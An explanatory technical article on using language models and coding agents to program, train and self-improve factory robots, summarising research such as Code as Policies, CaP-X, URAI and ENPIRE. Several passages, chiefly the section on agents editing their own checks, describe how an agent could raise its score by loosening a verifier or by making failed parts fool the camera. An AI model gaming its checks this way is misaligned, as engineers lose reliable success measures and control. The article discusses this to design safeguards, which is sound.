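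The most relevant test for the kitting cell took place on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal supports from bulk containers and placed them in trays in the order each car required. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports a 96 percent success rate in what Google DeepMind calls a pilot. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

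These figures are the developers' measurements of the whole system, and they don't show how much the simulations contributed. Training also included real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of touch-based manipulation data, and Argon helped researchers diagnose failed tasks. To isolate the effect of the simulations, Google DeepMind would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the two on the real robot. Ma and colleagues made that kind of comparison for DrEureka. Their study is still the better evidence that a language model's choices in simulation can help a real robot, although that robot's task was walking.

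A language model can also assign rewards directly, without writing code to compute them. In Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent that acts in game worlds, Gemini sets a task and estimates a reward for what the agent does, and the agent trains on the results. According to InfoQ (2025), the researchers claim that the agent improved this way on tasks it had previously failed. Nobody has to write a reward formula, but engineers then have none to inspect, and a robot could learn to exploit Gemini's errors just as it can exploit an image classifier's.

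### Checking a machine-written reward

Engineers can find many faults in a reward before training anything. They collect recordings of, say, 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, all with the same time limit, and calculate the total reward for each. Every success should score higher than every failure. The failures should include near misses such as hovering, an upside-down part, a half-inserted pipe and the wrong support. In the tray example, the first reward would give a hovering robot 82.4 and a correct placement 30.5, so a single recording of hovering would reveal the fault. An upside-down part would score the same as a correct one. The engineers must withhold these recordings from the model that writes the reward, or it may fit the formula to them.

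This check covers only the failures somebody thought to record, and training may produce others. After training, the engineer should watch the attempts with the highest rewards and any others that scored well but failed according to F. If one reward term keeps growing while the success rate stays flat, the policy is probably increasing that term without doing the job.

The last check takes place on the real cell, with measurements not used in the reward or in F. A gauge can confirm the support's position, and a person can check which way up it is.

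If the team tries several policies and keeps the best, as in DrEureka, it needs to test that policy again. Suppose 16 policies all have a true success rate of 80 percent, and each gets 20 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds 19 or 20 times is about 68 percent, so the team would probably pick a policy that looks at least 95 percent reliable. A new set of attempts with only the chosen policy removes this bias.

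## Having a coding agent write the robot's control program

A language model can write the robot's control program directly, an approach researchers call code as policy. In Eureka, the model instead writes a reward for training a network.

### A program built from ready-made functions

In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, a prompt listing primitives, which are ready-made functions for perception or movement. One returned the position of a named object, and another placed one object on top of another. The prompt also contained a few examples, each with an instruction written as a comment and the code that carries it out. Codex then wrote code for new instructions.

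One instruction was to move a red block to the right in 5-centimetre steps while it was to the left of a blue bowl. Codex wrote a loop that checked both positions before every move, although the examples in its prompt contained no such loop. SayCan would have needed a trained skill for that movement. Codex also turned vague words into numbers. In one of the prompt's examples, moving a bowl "toward the left" meant moving it 30 centimetres, and Codex moved a block "a bit to the right" by 10 centimetres.

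If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the software prompts the model to write that function based on its name and how the program uses it. The model can therefore write the outline first and fill in the details later.

In the kitting cell, a program for placing the engine support might look like this:

```
def place_support(variant):
    for attempt in range(3):
        part = find_object("engine support " + variant)
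        if part is None:
            break
        pick_up(part)
        if held_variant() == variant:
            put_in_slot("support")
            return
        put_back()
    call_operator("No support " + variant + " in the tray")
```

The model contributes the order of the steps, the limit of three attempts and the decision to call someone. The primitives already solve most of the rest:

| Primitive | What it already solves |
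|---|---|
| `find_object` | Locating the container and separating one support from the heap |
| `pick_up` | Where to grip, how hard, and a path that misses the container's walls |
| `held_variant` | Telling support A from support B, and noticing an empty gripper |
| `put_in_slot` | Where the slot is, which way up the part goes and how hard to press |

These were the hard parts for the KittingBot team. If `pick_up` can't free a support that lies against the container's wall, this program will fail three times and call the operator.

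Liang and colleagues' software checks each program before running it and rejects any that import other software or use certain Python commands that could run hidden code. This check protects the computer, but it doesn't stop a program from driving the arm into the tray.

### Taking the ready-made functions away

A high success rate with such primitives may be due more to the engineers who wrote them than to the model. To separate the two contributions, *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each task had 100 trials per condition.

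In the easiest condition, the models had high-level primitives and the exact position of every object. In the hardest, they had only basic functions and short descriptions of them. To pick up a support with those, a program has to:

1. ask an image network which pixels belong to the support;
2. combine those pixels with the depth image to get points in space;
3. convert the points from the camera's coordinates to the robot's;
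4. choose a grip point and an angle for the gripper;
5. calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there.

Success rose steadily as the primitives handled more of this work. Some programs for the hardest condition didn't run, but that explains only part of the drop. Each extra step also adds a chance of error. If a model got each of these five steps right 90 percent of the time (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the whole program would work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Examples of how to use the basic functions helped almost every model.

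No model matched the 88.5 percent achieved by human-written programs in the hardest condition. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote these programs using the same functions as the models. The comparison favours the people because they could test and debug their work, whereas each model had to write its program in one go.

High-level primitives also restrict what a program can do. With the basic functions, some models wrote programs that tried another way of finding an object when the first failed, which a program that can only call `find_object` can't do.

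### Why text helps and raw images hurt

Fu and colleagues then let the models see what happened and write another program, without putting the objects back. With printed output and error messages as feedback, most models succeeded more often. The better models added print statements to learn what the robot had measured. In the kitting cell, a program could print the support's height after lifting it. A height of 2 millimetres instead of 100 would mean the gripper had closed on nothing, and the next program could choose another grip.

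Adding the camera image to the text made the results worse. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models have rarely trained on code together with pictures of a physical task, but they didn't test this explanation. The results were best when a separate vision-language model described the scene in words, then reported after each program ran what had changed and whether the task was complete. A coding model can act on a sentence such as "the support is in the tray, but upside down", but it doesn't receive any information the description leaves out.

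For Gemini 3 Pro, basic functions with these descriptions worked better than high-level primitives without feedback. Fu and colleagues built on this in an agent called CaP-Agent0. They gave it a library of nine useful functions, selected from those that models had written in successful programs. At each turn, the agent generates nine candidate programs and merges them into one. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, though nobody revised the human programs while they ran.

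### Training the model that writes the code

Reinforcement learning can also improve the coding model. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small openly available model, with a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, the simulator runs them, and each program gets a score relative to its group:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

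If two of eight programs succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful program then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write code like the programs with a positive advantage.

| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
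|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

During training, the programs received exact object positions from the simulator. Noisy measurements can make a correct program fail, and training would then discourage that program. The skill carried over to the real arm because the programs call the same functions there. However, the model was trained and tested with high-level primitives, so the results show that a small model can learn to use such functions but don't show that it can work without them. The real-robot figures come from only 25 trials per task.

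### One agent writes the tools, another chooses among them

In URAI, a system that Ge and colleagues presented in September 2026, a programming agent guided by a person in ordinary language writes and tests tools in advance, each covering a complete motion. The pick-and-place tool, for example, approaches the object, grips it, carries it, puts it down and retreats. The tools then stay fixed. An execution agent looks at the camera images, picks one tool and the points in the image where the tool should act, and looks again when the motion is over.

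Ge and colleagues tested four models as the execution agent on five simulated tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark: pouring liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, swapping blocks and stacking blocks. For comparison, the same models controlled the robot directly by giving one target position for the fingertips after another. Time and tokens (the units of text that a model produces) are averages per episode, meaning one attempt at a task:

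| Execution agent | Success, direct | Success, URAI | Minutes, direct | Minutes, URAI | Tokens, direct | Tokens, URAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | 48% | 21.4 | 20.2 | 44,300 | 40,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 52% | 13.8 | 9.4 | 6,900 | 4,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | 52% | 25.0 | 17.4 | 52,800 | 30,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 60% | 17.4 | 13.4 | 32,300 | 20,000 |

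Overall, the success rate rose from 18 to 53 percent. Much of the increase came from the block-swapping task, which the agents solved in 19 of 20 episodes with URAI and in none without it. One of the tools for that task already contained a procedure for placing a block on a pad, so the agents had less to work out. Excluding this task, the success rate rose from 22.5 to 42.5 percent.

A more informative test compared writing a program with choosing tools one at a time, using the same tools in both conditions. In the first condition, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra inspected the scene and then wrote one program that called the tools and could react to their results. The program ran to the end without further input from the model and succeeded in 24 percent of episodes. In the second, the same two models chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one, and they succeeded in 56 percent.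 A model that looks again after each motion can respond to situations that a program can't handle because its author didn't anticipate them.

Each model had only five episodes per task. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, so the figures for single tasks are very imprecise. The overall comparisons are much more reliable because they pool 100 pairs of episodes for direct control and 50 for the program.

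A human operator who used the same tools by clicking on the image succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, so the tools were good enough for most of the work. The agents' weakness was choosing where to use them. When folding clothes, the agents often aimed for the tip of the sleeve, and the robot's fingers closed without catching any fabric.

On a real two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra poured blocks and served hot dogs in ten of ten trials each, folded clothes in eight and tossed blocks into a bowl in seven. Putting one block into a bowl took 61 seconds on average. At that pace, a kit of six parts (a support, a pipe and four screws) would take six minutes, but the cell has one minute per kit. The robot also couldn't regulate force. Ge and colleagues didn't measure what it cost to write the tools.

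### A harder exam with plain robot controls

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, gave general-purpose coding agents the robot's own control interface and let them decide how to use it. An agent could send commands one by one, write a program, or train a policy. The exam, released in November 2026, has 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 kinds of robot, and up to three settings for each task:

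- Standard: the agent gets camera images and joint readings, and the simulation waits while it thinks. It usually can't start over, though some groups of tasks allow a few resets.
- Realtime: the same, but the simulation keeps running.
- Privileged: the agent knows the exact state of every object and can reset as often as it likes.

The team reports results on 456 core tasks, after removing tasks that they judged easy or that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on the whole exam. These are the three strongest of the eight agents:

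| Agent | Standard, 456 tasks | Realtime, 54 tasks | Privileged, 391 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 9.3% | 42.7% |

On the 391 tasks with both a Standard and a Privileged version, GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of the Standard versions, which provided only sensors, and 77 percent of the Privileged versions, which provided exact positions and resets. Wang and colleagues then added these advantages to the sensors-only version, separately and together. In these runs, which included some Realtime tests, the model solved 28 percent with neither advantage, 45 percent with exact positions, 53 percent with unlimited resets, and 68 percent with both.

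For precise steps such as assembling parts, being able to reset and try again helped more than knowing exact positions. The team reran the tasks that GPT-6 Astra had failed at such a step. It solved 19 percent of them in an ordinary second attempt, with only the success signal hidden, 21 percent with exact positions, and 36 percent with resets. In a real robot cell, few such retries are possible because somebody has to put the parts back. ENPIRE and similar systems try to automate that work.

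How often the agents failed also depended strongly on the operation. With only sensors, the eight agents together failed at 32 percent of the placing steps they reached, 42 percent of the picking steps and 64 percent of the inserting steps. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had to put a key in a lock. It located both in the depth images but dropped the key at least nine times and got no closer than about 9 millimetres. In most tasks, agents failed most often at the first step, so many never reached the later ones.

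An attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the Standard setting cost $27.10 on average at list prices. About one in three attempts succeeded, so each solved task cost roughly $81. Success also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feedback. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 22 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. All of these results come from simulation. Each agent attempted each test only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

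### When agents train a policy

The agents trained a policy in only 6 of the 1,489 attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled. In the Standard setting, they mostly sent one short command sequence at a time and looked at the result. When the simulation kept running, they wrote programs in 97 percent of the sampled attempts, because the robot couldn't pause while the model worked out its next command.

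A soccer match between humanoid robots was the exception. In one version of the task, the agents got a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of how to train a walking policy. Across the Standard and Realtime settings, they trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, all with trained policies. In the other version, they wrote the walking movements by hand, and none of the 20 attempts won. The versions differed in several ways, including the example in the instructions, so we can't tell which difference led the agents to train a policy.

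The result fits the earlier evidence on where training helps. Walking requires constant small corrections that are hard to write as rules, and a simulator can easily provide the practice. An agent in the kitting cell would have a similar reason to train a policy for pressing pipes into tight holders, but it would need a simulator that models friction accurately, or practice time on the real arm.

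### Code compared with a VLA

A program is easier to inspect than a VLA. If `place_support` puts the wrong part in the tray, an engineer can check the log to see what `held_variant` returned and which branch ran. With a VLA, the engineer has the images and the movements but has to guess what caused the mistake. But if a primitive such as `held_variant` calls a trained network and the network's output is wrong, the engineer can't find out why by reading the program.

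Code is weaker when the robot has to respond continuously to contact. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other inputs, says the central bottleneck is that code works in separate, symbolic steps while physical movement is continuous and uncertain. Fu and colleagues likewise call programs brittle for insertion and pouring. HIL-SERL's trained networks reached 100 percent success on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. Each network learned one task on one robot, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of general agents, but the gap is large enough to prefer training for such movements.

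How fast code runs depends on whether a model is involved during execution. A finished program does not wait for a model, and a VLA such as π0.7 supplies up to 50 positions a second. An execution agent that thinks between motions is far too slow to fill a tray a minute, but Ge and colleagues' results suggest that removing it greatly lowers the success rate. A sensible compromise is to have a tested program fill the trays and call the agent only when the program has no branch for what happened. If 2 percent of trays need three minutes of the agent's time (invented figures), that adds an average of 3.6 seconds per tray. A factory cell is also more predictable than a benchmark, so its program should encounter fewer unexpected situations.

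The evidence is mixed on whether coding agents adapt better than learned policies. On the RoboDojo leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra with ready-made tools kept far more of its success than learned policies did when layouts changed. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with VLAs on a different benchmark, LIBERO-PRO. When they swapped the positions of objects, π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, averaged 25 percent success and CaP-Agent0 20 percent. When they changed the instruction to require handling a different object, CaP-Agent0 averaged 16 percent and π0.5 less than 1 percent. Code seems to have its clearest advantage when the request changes, as it does with every car in kitting, but neither system was nearly reliable enough for a factory.

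A VLA needs demonstrations, computing time for training and perhaps practice on the robot before it does any useful work. Having an agent write the program requires good primitives and some paid attempts. If a working program took 50 attempts at $27 each, the bill would be $1,350, which is small next to the price of the cell. Having an agent make decisions during operation would instead add a charge for every tray, and the total would soon exceed the price of the robot.

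### Combining the two

Fu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, having a coding agent order the steps and recover from errors while a VLA makes the movements. Ge and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which GPT-6 Astra could accept or correct the movements that π0.5 proposed. This used fewer tokens, but accepted movements could also run longer than the agent's own, so the reduction can't be attributed to the combination alone.

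Combining code with a learned model still makes sense when one movement depends on contact and the rest of the job depends on rules. In the kitting cell, `put_in_slot("pipe")` could call a small trained network or a VLA, and code could handle the car's order, the variant check and the empty containers. The program also needs an independent check of whether the movement worked, such as a sensor in the slot, to determine whether to try again.

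Some jobs don't need both an agent-written program and a learned policy. If a fixture holds every part in the same place, a waypoint program is cheaper than either. If the whole job is one long movement with contact, like folding a shirt, there are few decisions to program.

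## Letting agents run the cycle of testing and improvement

Suppose a coding agent has written the kitting program, and its function for pressing pipes into their holders succeeds in 80 percent of attempts. An engineer would normally watch the failures, ask the agent for a change, pull the pipes out and restart the robot. Several research systems from 2026 leave most of this cycle to agents. Their developers often call this self-improvement, a term that can refer to very different changes.

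### What an agent can change

An agent can make the kitting robot better by changing:

- the control program, for example by tilting the pipe before pressing it in;
- the tools that programs call, such as `find_object`;
- the training recipe, meaning the data, algorithm and settings used to train a network;
- the stored skills, which are code or notes from earlier tasks that an agent can consult later;
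- the weights of the network that moves the robot, or of the coding model itself.

The systems compared here do not change the coding model's weights. Writing a hundred robot programs therefore does not make Claude or GPT itself more skilled, and any lessons from that work have to be saved in files the model can read.

Jena and colleagues use three tests to classify such systems. An agent has feedback if it reads the result of running its program and revises the program within the same task. A new instruction from the foreman doesn't count as feedback. The agent has memory if it saves something during one task, such as working on pipes, and retrieves it during another, such as working on screws. It has search if it keeps several candidate programs, runs them and selects among them by their results, whereas repeatedly repairing one program counts only as feedback.

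Of the 30 code-writing systems that Jena and colleagues compare, three pass all three tests: ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw. The tests cover a system's mechanisms rather than its results, so a system could pass them all and still get worse. Jena and colleagues point out that no standard benchmark measures how success on unfamiliar test cases changes as a system gains experience. Their summary table lists the three systems as working without gradient training, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, but ENPIRE's agents did train networks.

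### Building the checks before practice starts

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent its own robot station, with two arms and a graphics processor for training, and used up to eight stations. The tasks were Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into a target position without gripping it), inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

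Unattended practice requires something to put the parts back and judge each attempt. In a preparatory stage, the agents therefore write three pieces of software, which people assess and have them correct:

1. Limits define where and how the arms may move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure. The gripper's force is also capped, so a bad contact makes it stall instead of damaging the part.
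2. A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. For pins, the agent combined the camera's view of the tip with insertion depth and force. For zip ties, it used two cameras, because a strap can seem to pass through the head when seen from only one side.
3. A reset restores the starting position. For the graphics card, the robot locates the board, pulls the card out, checks its grip by the motor's torque and carries the card to a parking position.

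Resets often return the robot to the point just before the hardest movement. In pin insertion, the robot picks up the pin and holds it over the hole during the reset, so the policy practises only the insertion. This saves robot time, but a kitting team would have to test the whole sequence separately.

The agent couldn't train the zip-tie check on the labelled test recordings or change how the check was scored, but it could study the check's mistakes on those recordings. It could still use those mistakes to fit the check to the recordings, so a cautious team would keep another set hidden from the agent.

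Once people have accepted the limits, verifier and reset, the agents can use them but can't change them.

### Practice on real robots

In the second stage, each agent must get its robot to succeed in 50 consecutive attempts. The agent reads logs, watches videos, searches the research literature, edits the control or training code and runs the robot again. Agents at different stations share their work through Git, a version-control system, and copy changes that helped at other stations. On the pin task, the largest highlighted gain, 10.8 percentage points, came from a training term that kept the policy close to demonstrated actions. Compensating for the controller's errors added 1.3 points, and changing the batch size added 0.9.

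Xiao and colleagues report 99 percent success on Push-T, pins and zip ties, but they count a run as a success if the robot finishes within eight retries. A policy that fails more often than it succeeds on a single try could in principle reach 99 percent by this measure. The operator of a cell with 60 seconds per tray also needs to know how many retries a typical pipe takes.

Before that, the team tested Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 on Push-T, using only hand-coded rules. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real table, which the team attributes to friction and object movements that varied between trials. Newer models might succeed on the real table, but the result is a good reason not to choose an agent by its success in simulation.

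Having more robots shortened the search. With eight stations instead of one, the time to solve Push-T fell from about five hours to two, although total robot time rose from about five hours to 16. The time for pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Token use grew faster than the number of agents. At a constant rate per agent, eight agents working for 40 minutes would have used about 3.6 times as many tokens as one agent working for 90. The actual increase was larger, partly because the agents spent more time summarising one another's work. They also spent a smaller share of their time running the robots. A manufacturer that has one cell and can leave it running over a weekend has little reason to pay for a faster search.

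### Why agents must not edit their own checks

An agent told to raise the success rate could do so by loosening the verifier. In the kitting cell, it could change the required insertion depth from 20 millimetres to 15, and the half-inserted pipes would count as successes. The agent might have a plausible reason, such as a noisy depth reading. After that, nobody could compare the new success rate with the old one.

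Freezing the verifier prevents this but doesn't correct its errors. In an invented example, the robot seats 80 of 100 pipes and the verifier wrongly accepts one of the 20 failures, so the measured success rate is 81 percent. The agent then changes the movement so that failed pipes lean against the holder, where the camera mistakes 12 of them for seated pipes. The measured rate rises to 92 percent, although 20 pipes are still not seated properly.

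The freeze also has to be enforced technically. ENPIRE's agents worked in a sandbox but had unrestricted internet access and did not need permission for each command. In a factory, the verifier and its threshold should be kept on a computer that the agents can query but not write to.

People still have to choose the task, record the examples, judge the checks, supply demonstrations for some training methods, and repair whatever breaks. Xiao and colleagues say this human effort is needed only once, which is fair for eight identical robots doing one task. In kitting, a new pipe variant would probably need new examples and a new reset, so the effort would recur with each variant. The times of two hours and 40 minutes don't include this preparation.

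### What the systems keep

Four other systems differ from ENPIRE mainly in what they save:

- Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, store notes on successful repairs. Each note describes the failure, when the repair applies, and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, maintain one code library for all tasks. On new tasks, 83 percent of the code that runs comes from it.
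- Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang (2026), in *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software*, keep complete programs from earlier tasks and let an agent copy whatever it finds useful.
- *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes a method that produces one finished program per task. The agent can ask a person for a demonstration or build a simulation while it writes the program.

| System | What agents change | How it tests a change | Result on real robots |
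|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Control code, training code and settings | Frozen verifier on the real robot | 99% on three tasks, with up to eight retries |
| ASPIRE | Control programs and repair notes | Practice scenes, then a second agent tries to reproduce the repair | Less debugging with skills from simulation; solved a Rubik's Cube |
| Embodied Turing Machines | Shared library and task programs | Separate validation scenes, and checks that old tasks run as before | None, simulation only |
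| ACE-CaP-0 | One program per task | Trials on the robot, some in simulation | 221 of 240 attempts on eight tasks |
| Kuroki and colleagues | Program for the current task | Practice scenes, with validation scenes to choose what to store | 11 of 15 attempts on three tasks, without reusing stored programs |

One of ASPIRE's stored repairs came from a simulated robot that had to pick up a radio from a table. The robot detected the radio but never reached it. A record of every function call showed that the path planner kept rejecting the destination because it was within 20 centimetres of the table's edge. The agent wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach, and the system saved that routine instead of the whole program for picking up the radio. In the kitting cell, an agent could save a similar repair for reaching past a container's wall.

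The real-robot results of ACE-CaP-0 are the most useful of these for a manufacturer. The team froze each program before its 30 final attempts, which ran without help from a person or a coding agent. During development, people reset each task by hand at most ten times, not counting resets for demonstrations. The programs succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts on seven of the eight tasks. But they took 0.97 to 2.27 minutes on average for jobs such as inserting a charger plug, so they would be too slow for a one-minute tray.

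### Help at the right moment

The *ACE-CaP-0* team also developed a program for the charger plug in six ways:

| Help during development | Success in 30 final attempts | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations on request, simulation when needed | 100% | 2.6 h |
| Robot demonstrations on request | 87% | 3.7 h |
| Videos of human hands on request | 73% | 3.8 h |
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 h |
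| Robot demonstrations and advice, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 h |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then only simulation | 0% | 3.5 h |

The team ran each condition only once. The 30 attempts measure how reliable the resulting program is, but another run with the same kind of help might have produced a much better or worse program. The ranking in the middle of the table is therefore weak evidence.

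The program that scored zero failed when grasping the plug because the agent had tuned it to simulated images that were cleaner than real ones, and to a simulated depth camera that worked at closer range than the real one. An early trial on the robot would probably have revealed this. When the agent could move between the robot and the simulator, it used simulation to compare possible changes and the robot to check them. This took less time than working on the robot alone but used about 50% more output tokens.

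### Deciding whether to keep a change

Hu and colleagues let agents debug on one set of scenes and decide whether to accept a change on another. They accept it only if

successes with the change ≥ successes without it + ε

where ε is a margin larger than the variation between repeated runs. The margin matters more than it may seem. If two programs both have a true success rate of 80 percent and each gets 100 attempts, the new one will score at least five successes more than the old one about 21 percent of the time. With a margin of five, roughly one useless change in five would pass. With a margin of 12, about one in 50 would.

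A change can also harm other tasks that use the same library. Hu and colleagues' agents therefore add new behaviour as an option that is off by default. One task required lifting an object diagonally near the wall of a basket, so an agent added a lifting direction to the grasp function, with vertical as the default. Unit tests check that earlier tasks behave exactly as before. In the kitting cell, a tilt added to `put_in_slot` for pipes should likewise not change how the robot places supports.

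Lu and colleagues add a different safeguard. A new agent receives the proposed skill and attempts the original task on its own, and the skill enters the library only if that agent also succeeds. This filters out repairs that worked by luck or depended on something the first agent did not record.

RoboFoundry, a system from a group of universities in Singapore and China, uses a weaker check. It leaves the base model unchanged and rewrites the instructions, memory and skills around it. According to 机器之心's *具身智能开始卷系统了* (2026), a Chinese news report, a change must first fix the current task. Before making a rule permanent, the system applies it to old failures from other tasks and compares the proposed fixes with those that had worked. The system grades the results itself, so it may approve a rule that sounds right but that no robot has tried on those tasks.

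### Which gains carry over

An agent can appear to improve because it gets more attempts. If each new program has a 20 percent chance of working, an agent that learns nothing still has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that works in ten tries. *SEAR* (2026), a study of seven language models, separates learning from the effect of extra attempts with matched controls and a judge that the agents cannot influence. It found that control code and shared routines carried over to other tasks, while solutions to a specific task did not. Stored libraries helped most when a model already succeeded sometimes, but could also do harm.

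Kuroki and colleagues found both effects. Their agents first improved programs for four simulated kitchen tasks, raising average success from 28 to 64 percent. Other agents then wrote programs for nine new tasks, with the improved programs to consult, with only the unimproved first drafts, or with nothing:

| New tasks | Nothing to consult | First drafts | Improved programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four close to the old ones | 56% | 60% | 78% |
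| Five less similar ones | 37% | 27% | 40% |
| All nine | 45% | 41% | 57% |

The improved programs gave the best average, but most of the benefit was on tasks similar to earlier ones. Of the 32 additional successes compared with no programs, 17 came from turning off the microwave, which an earlier program had turned on. The first drafts helped even more than the improved programs at turning it off, perhaps because some improvements fitted the old task too closely. The agents also had labels from the simulator showing which pixels belonged to which object. In a separate test, average success fell from 65 to 35 percent without these labels.

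ASPIRE's skill library had a larger relative effect. With skills collected on 90 simulated tasks, ASPIRE succeeded in 31 percent of attempts at longer, unfamiliar tasks, compared with 4 percent for an earlier coding agent. A stronger model may help as much as a better library. In tests where ASPIRE could practise, its success rate with Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 99 percent over 80 tasks.

Hu and colleagues' library reached 70.2 percent on all 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, compared with 31.4 percent for the best system on the public leaderboard. But its programs had the exact shapes of the objects and the positions of the cameras, which the benchmark publishes and a factory would have to measure. On familiar kinds of layout, success was 76.7 percent in the validation scenes and 74.9 percent in the test scenes, so the programs hadn't simply memorised scenes. In the tasks that vary objects and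 surroundings, success fell from 77.3 percent on standard layouts to 54.1 percent on randomised ones.

There is less evidence from real robots. 机器之心 reports that after practising with a blue towel, RoboFoundry folded green and pink towels of different shapes and materials in more than 80 percent of attempts. The π0.5 model alone succeeded in less than 20 percent. ENPIRE's agents summarised what they had learned about pins, and agents working on the graphics card started from that summary and reached a high success rate. In both cases, the new task was similar to the earlier one. For the kitting cell, this suggests that a routine for freeing one jammed pipe will probably help with another, but the exact angle for one holder probably won't transfer.

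### How far "self-improvement" goes

A system improves its own means of improvement only if the changes it makes in earlier rounds make later rounds work better. ASPIRE comes close, because its library includes debugging methods as well as robot skills. RoboFoundry can change how it stores and retrieves experience. Kuroki and colleagues ran the clearest experiment, in which programs that had been improved on four old tasks made agents better at writing programs for nine new ones. But the experiment covers only one such step and doesn't show whether the gains would continue over many rounds.

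In all of these systems, people chose the goal and the basic procedure, and the coding model's weights stayed the same. ENPIRE's agents wrote their own verifier, but only with human guidance and before practice began. Hu and colleagues call their library a medium for recursive self-improvement and say its capabilities grow exponentially, but their graph of that growth is a schematic rather than a plot of measured data.

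Agents that raise a success rate without a person choosing each change can fairly be called "self-improving", but the term is misleading if it suggests that the robot becomes generally more capable. The 99 percent success rate in ENPIRE is an impressive result for particular tasks, with success defined in advance. Manufacturers often need exactly this kind of result, provided the verifier's definition of success matches their own.

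### A procedure for the kitting cell

Suppose the team wants agents to improve only the insertion of pipes, from 80 to 95 percent on the first try. (The numbers below are illustrative.)

1. Write down the requirement: the pipe is at least 20 millimetres deep, the force never exceeds 30 newtons, and the movement takes no more than eight seconds.
2. Set the force and movement limits in the robot's controller, where the agents can't change them.
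3. Record 200 attempts, including near misses, and measure each pipe's depth by hand. Give the agent half of them to build the verifier and keep the other half hidden to test it.
4. Have the agent write a reset that pulls the pipe out and presents it at a new angle. Run it 100 times and check that the starting positions are as varied as in production.
5. Divide the pipes into three groups, preferably from different deliveries: one for practice, one for deciding which changes to keep, and one for the final test. Lock the last group away.
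6. Freeze the verifier and the reset, then measure the current program.
7. Let the agents test ideas on the practice pipes. For each promising change, run the old and new programs 100 times each on the second group, in mixed order. Keep the change only if it gains at least 12 successes and does not make the supports or screws worse.
8. Run the chosen program once through the final test, on new pipes and with a depth gauge that played no part in practice. An engineer can then decide whether to approve it.

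At 15 seconds per attempt including the reset, the 200 attempts in step 7 take 50 minutes. Late in the process, a real improvement from 92 to 95 percent would usually produce fewer than 12 additional successes, so the team would need more attempts and a smaller margin to detect it.

Keeping some pipes out of practice matters because practice wears the parts. A pipe that has gone into the same holder 500 times may have a smoother end, and the holder may have widened. The success rate would then rise even if the program stayed the same. Running the old and new programs in mixed order removes most of this effect from the comparison, but the new program may still depend on worn parts. If it succeeds with 96 percent of the practice pipes and 82 percent of new ones, most of the gain was specific to the practice pipes. The team should then replace parts more often during practice. It also needs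 another untouched group for the next final test, because the agents have now learned from this one.

The agents should stop when the program reaches the target on the second group, when ten promising changes in a row have failed to qualify, or when they have used up the agreed robot hours, tokens or pipes. Some events should stop practice immediately:

| Sign | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
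| The verifier accepts pipes that the gauge rejects | The program exploits an error in the verifier | Correct the verifier, then measure old and new programs again |
| The old program's success rate rises too | Worn parts, or resets that have become easier | Replace the parts and compare the starting positions |
| Success rises only with more retries | The single attempt has not improved | Score the first attempt and the time separately |
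| The program contains fixed positions from the practice scenes | It has memorised the set-up | Move the holder slightly and repeat |
| The force limit stops the robot more often | The agent is trying to succeed by pressing harder | Return to the last accepted program and inspect the holder |

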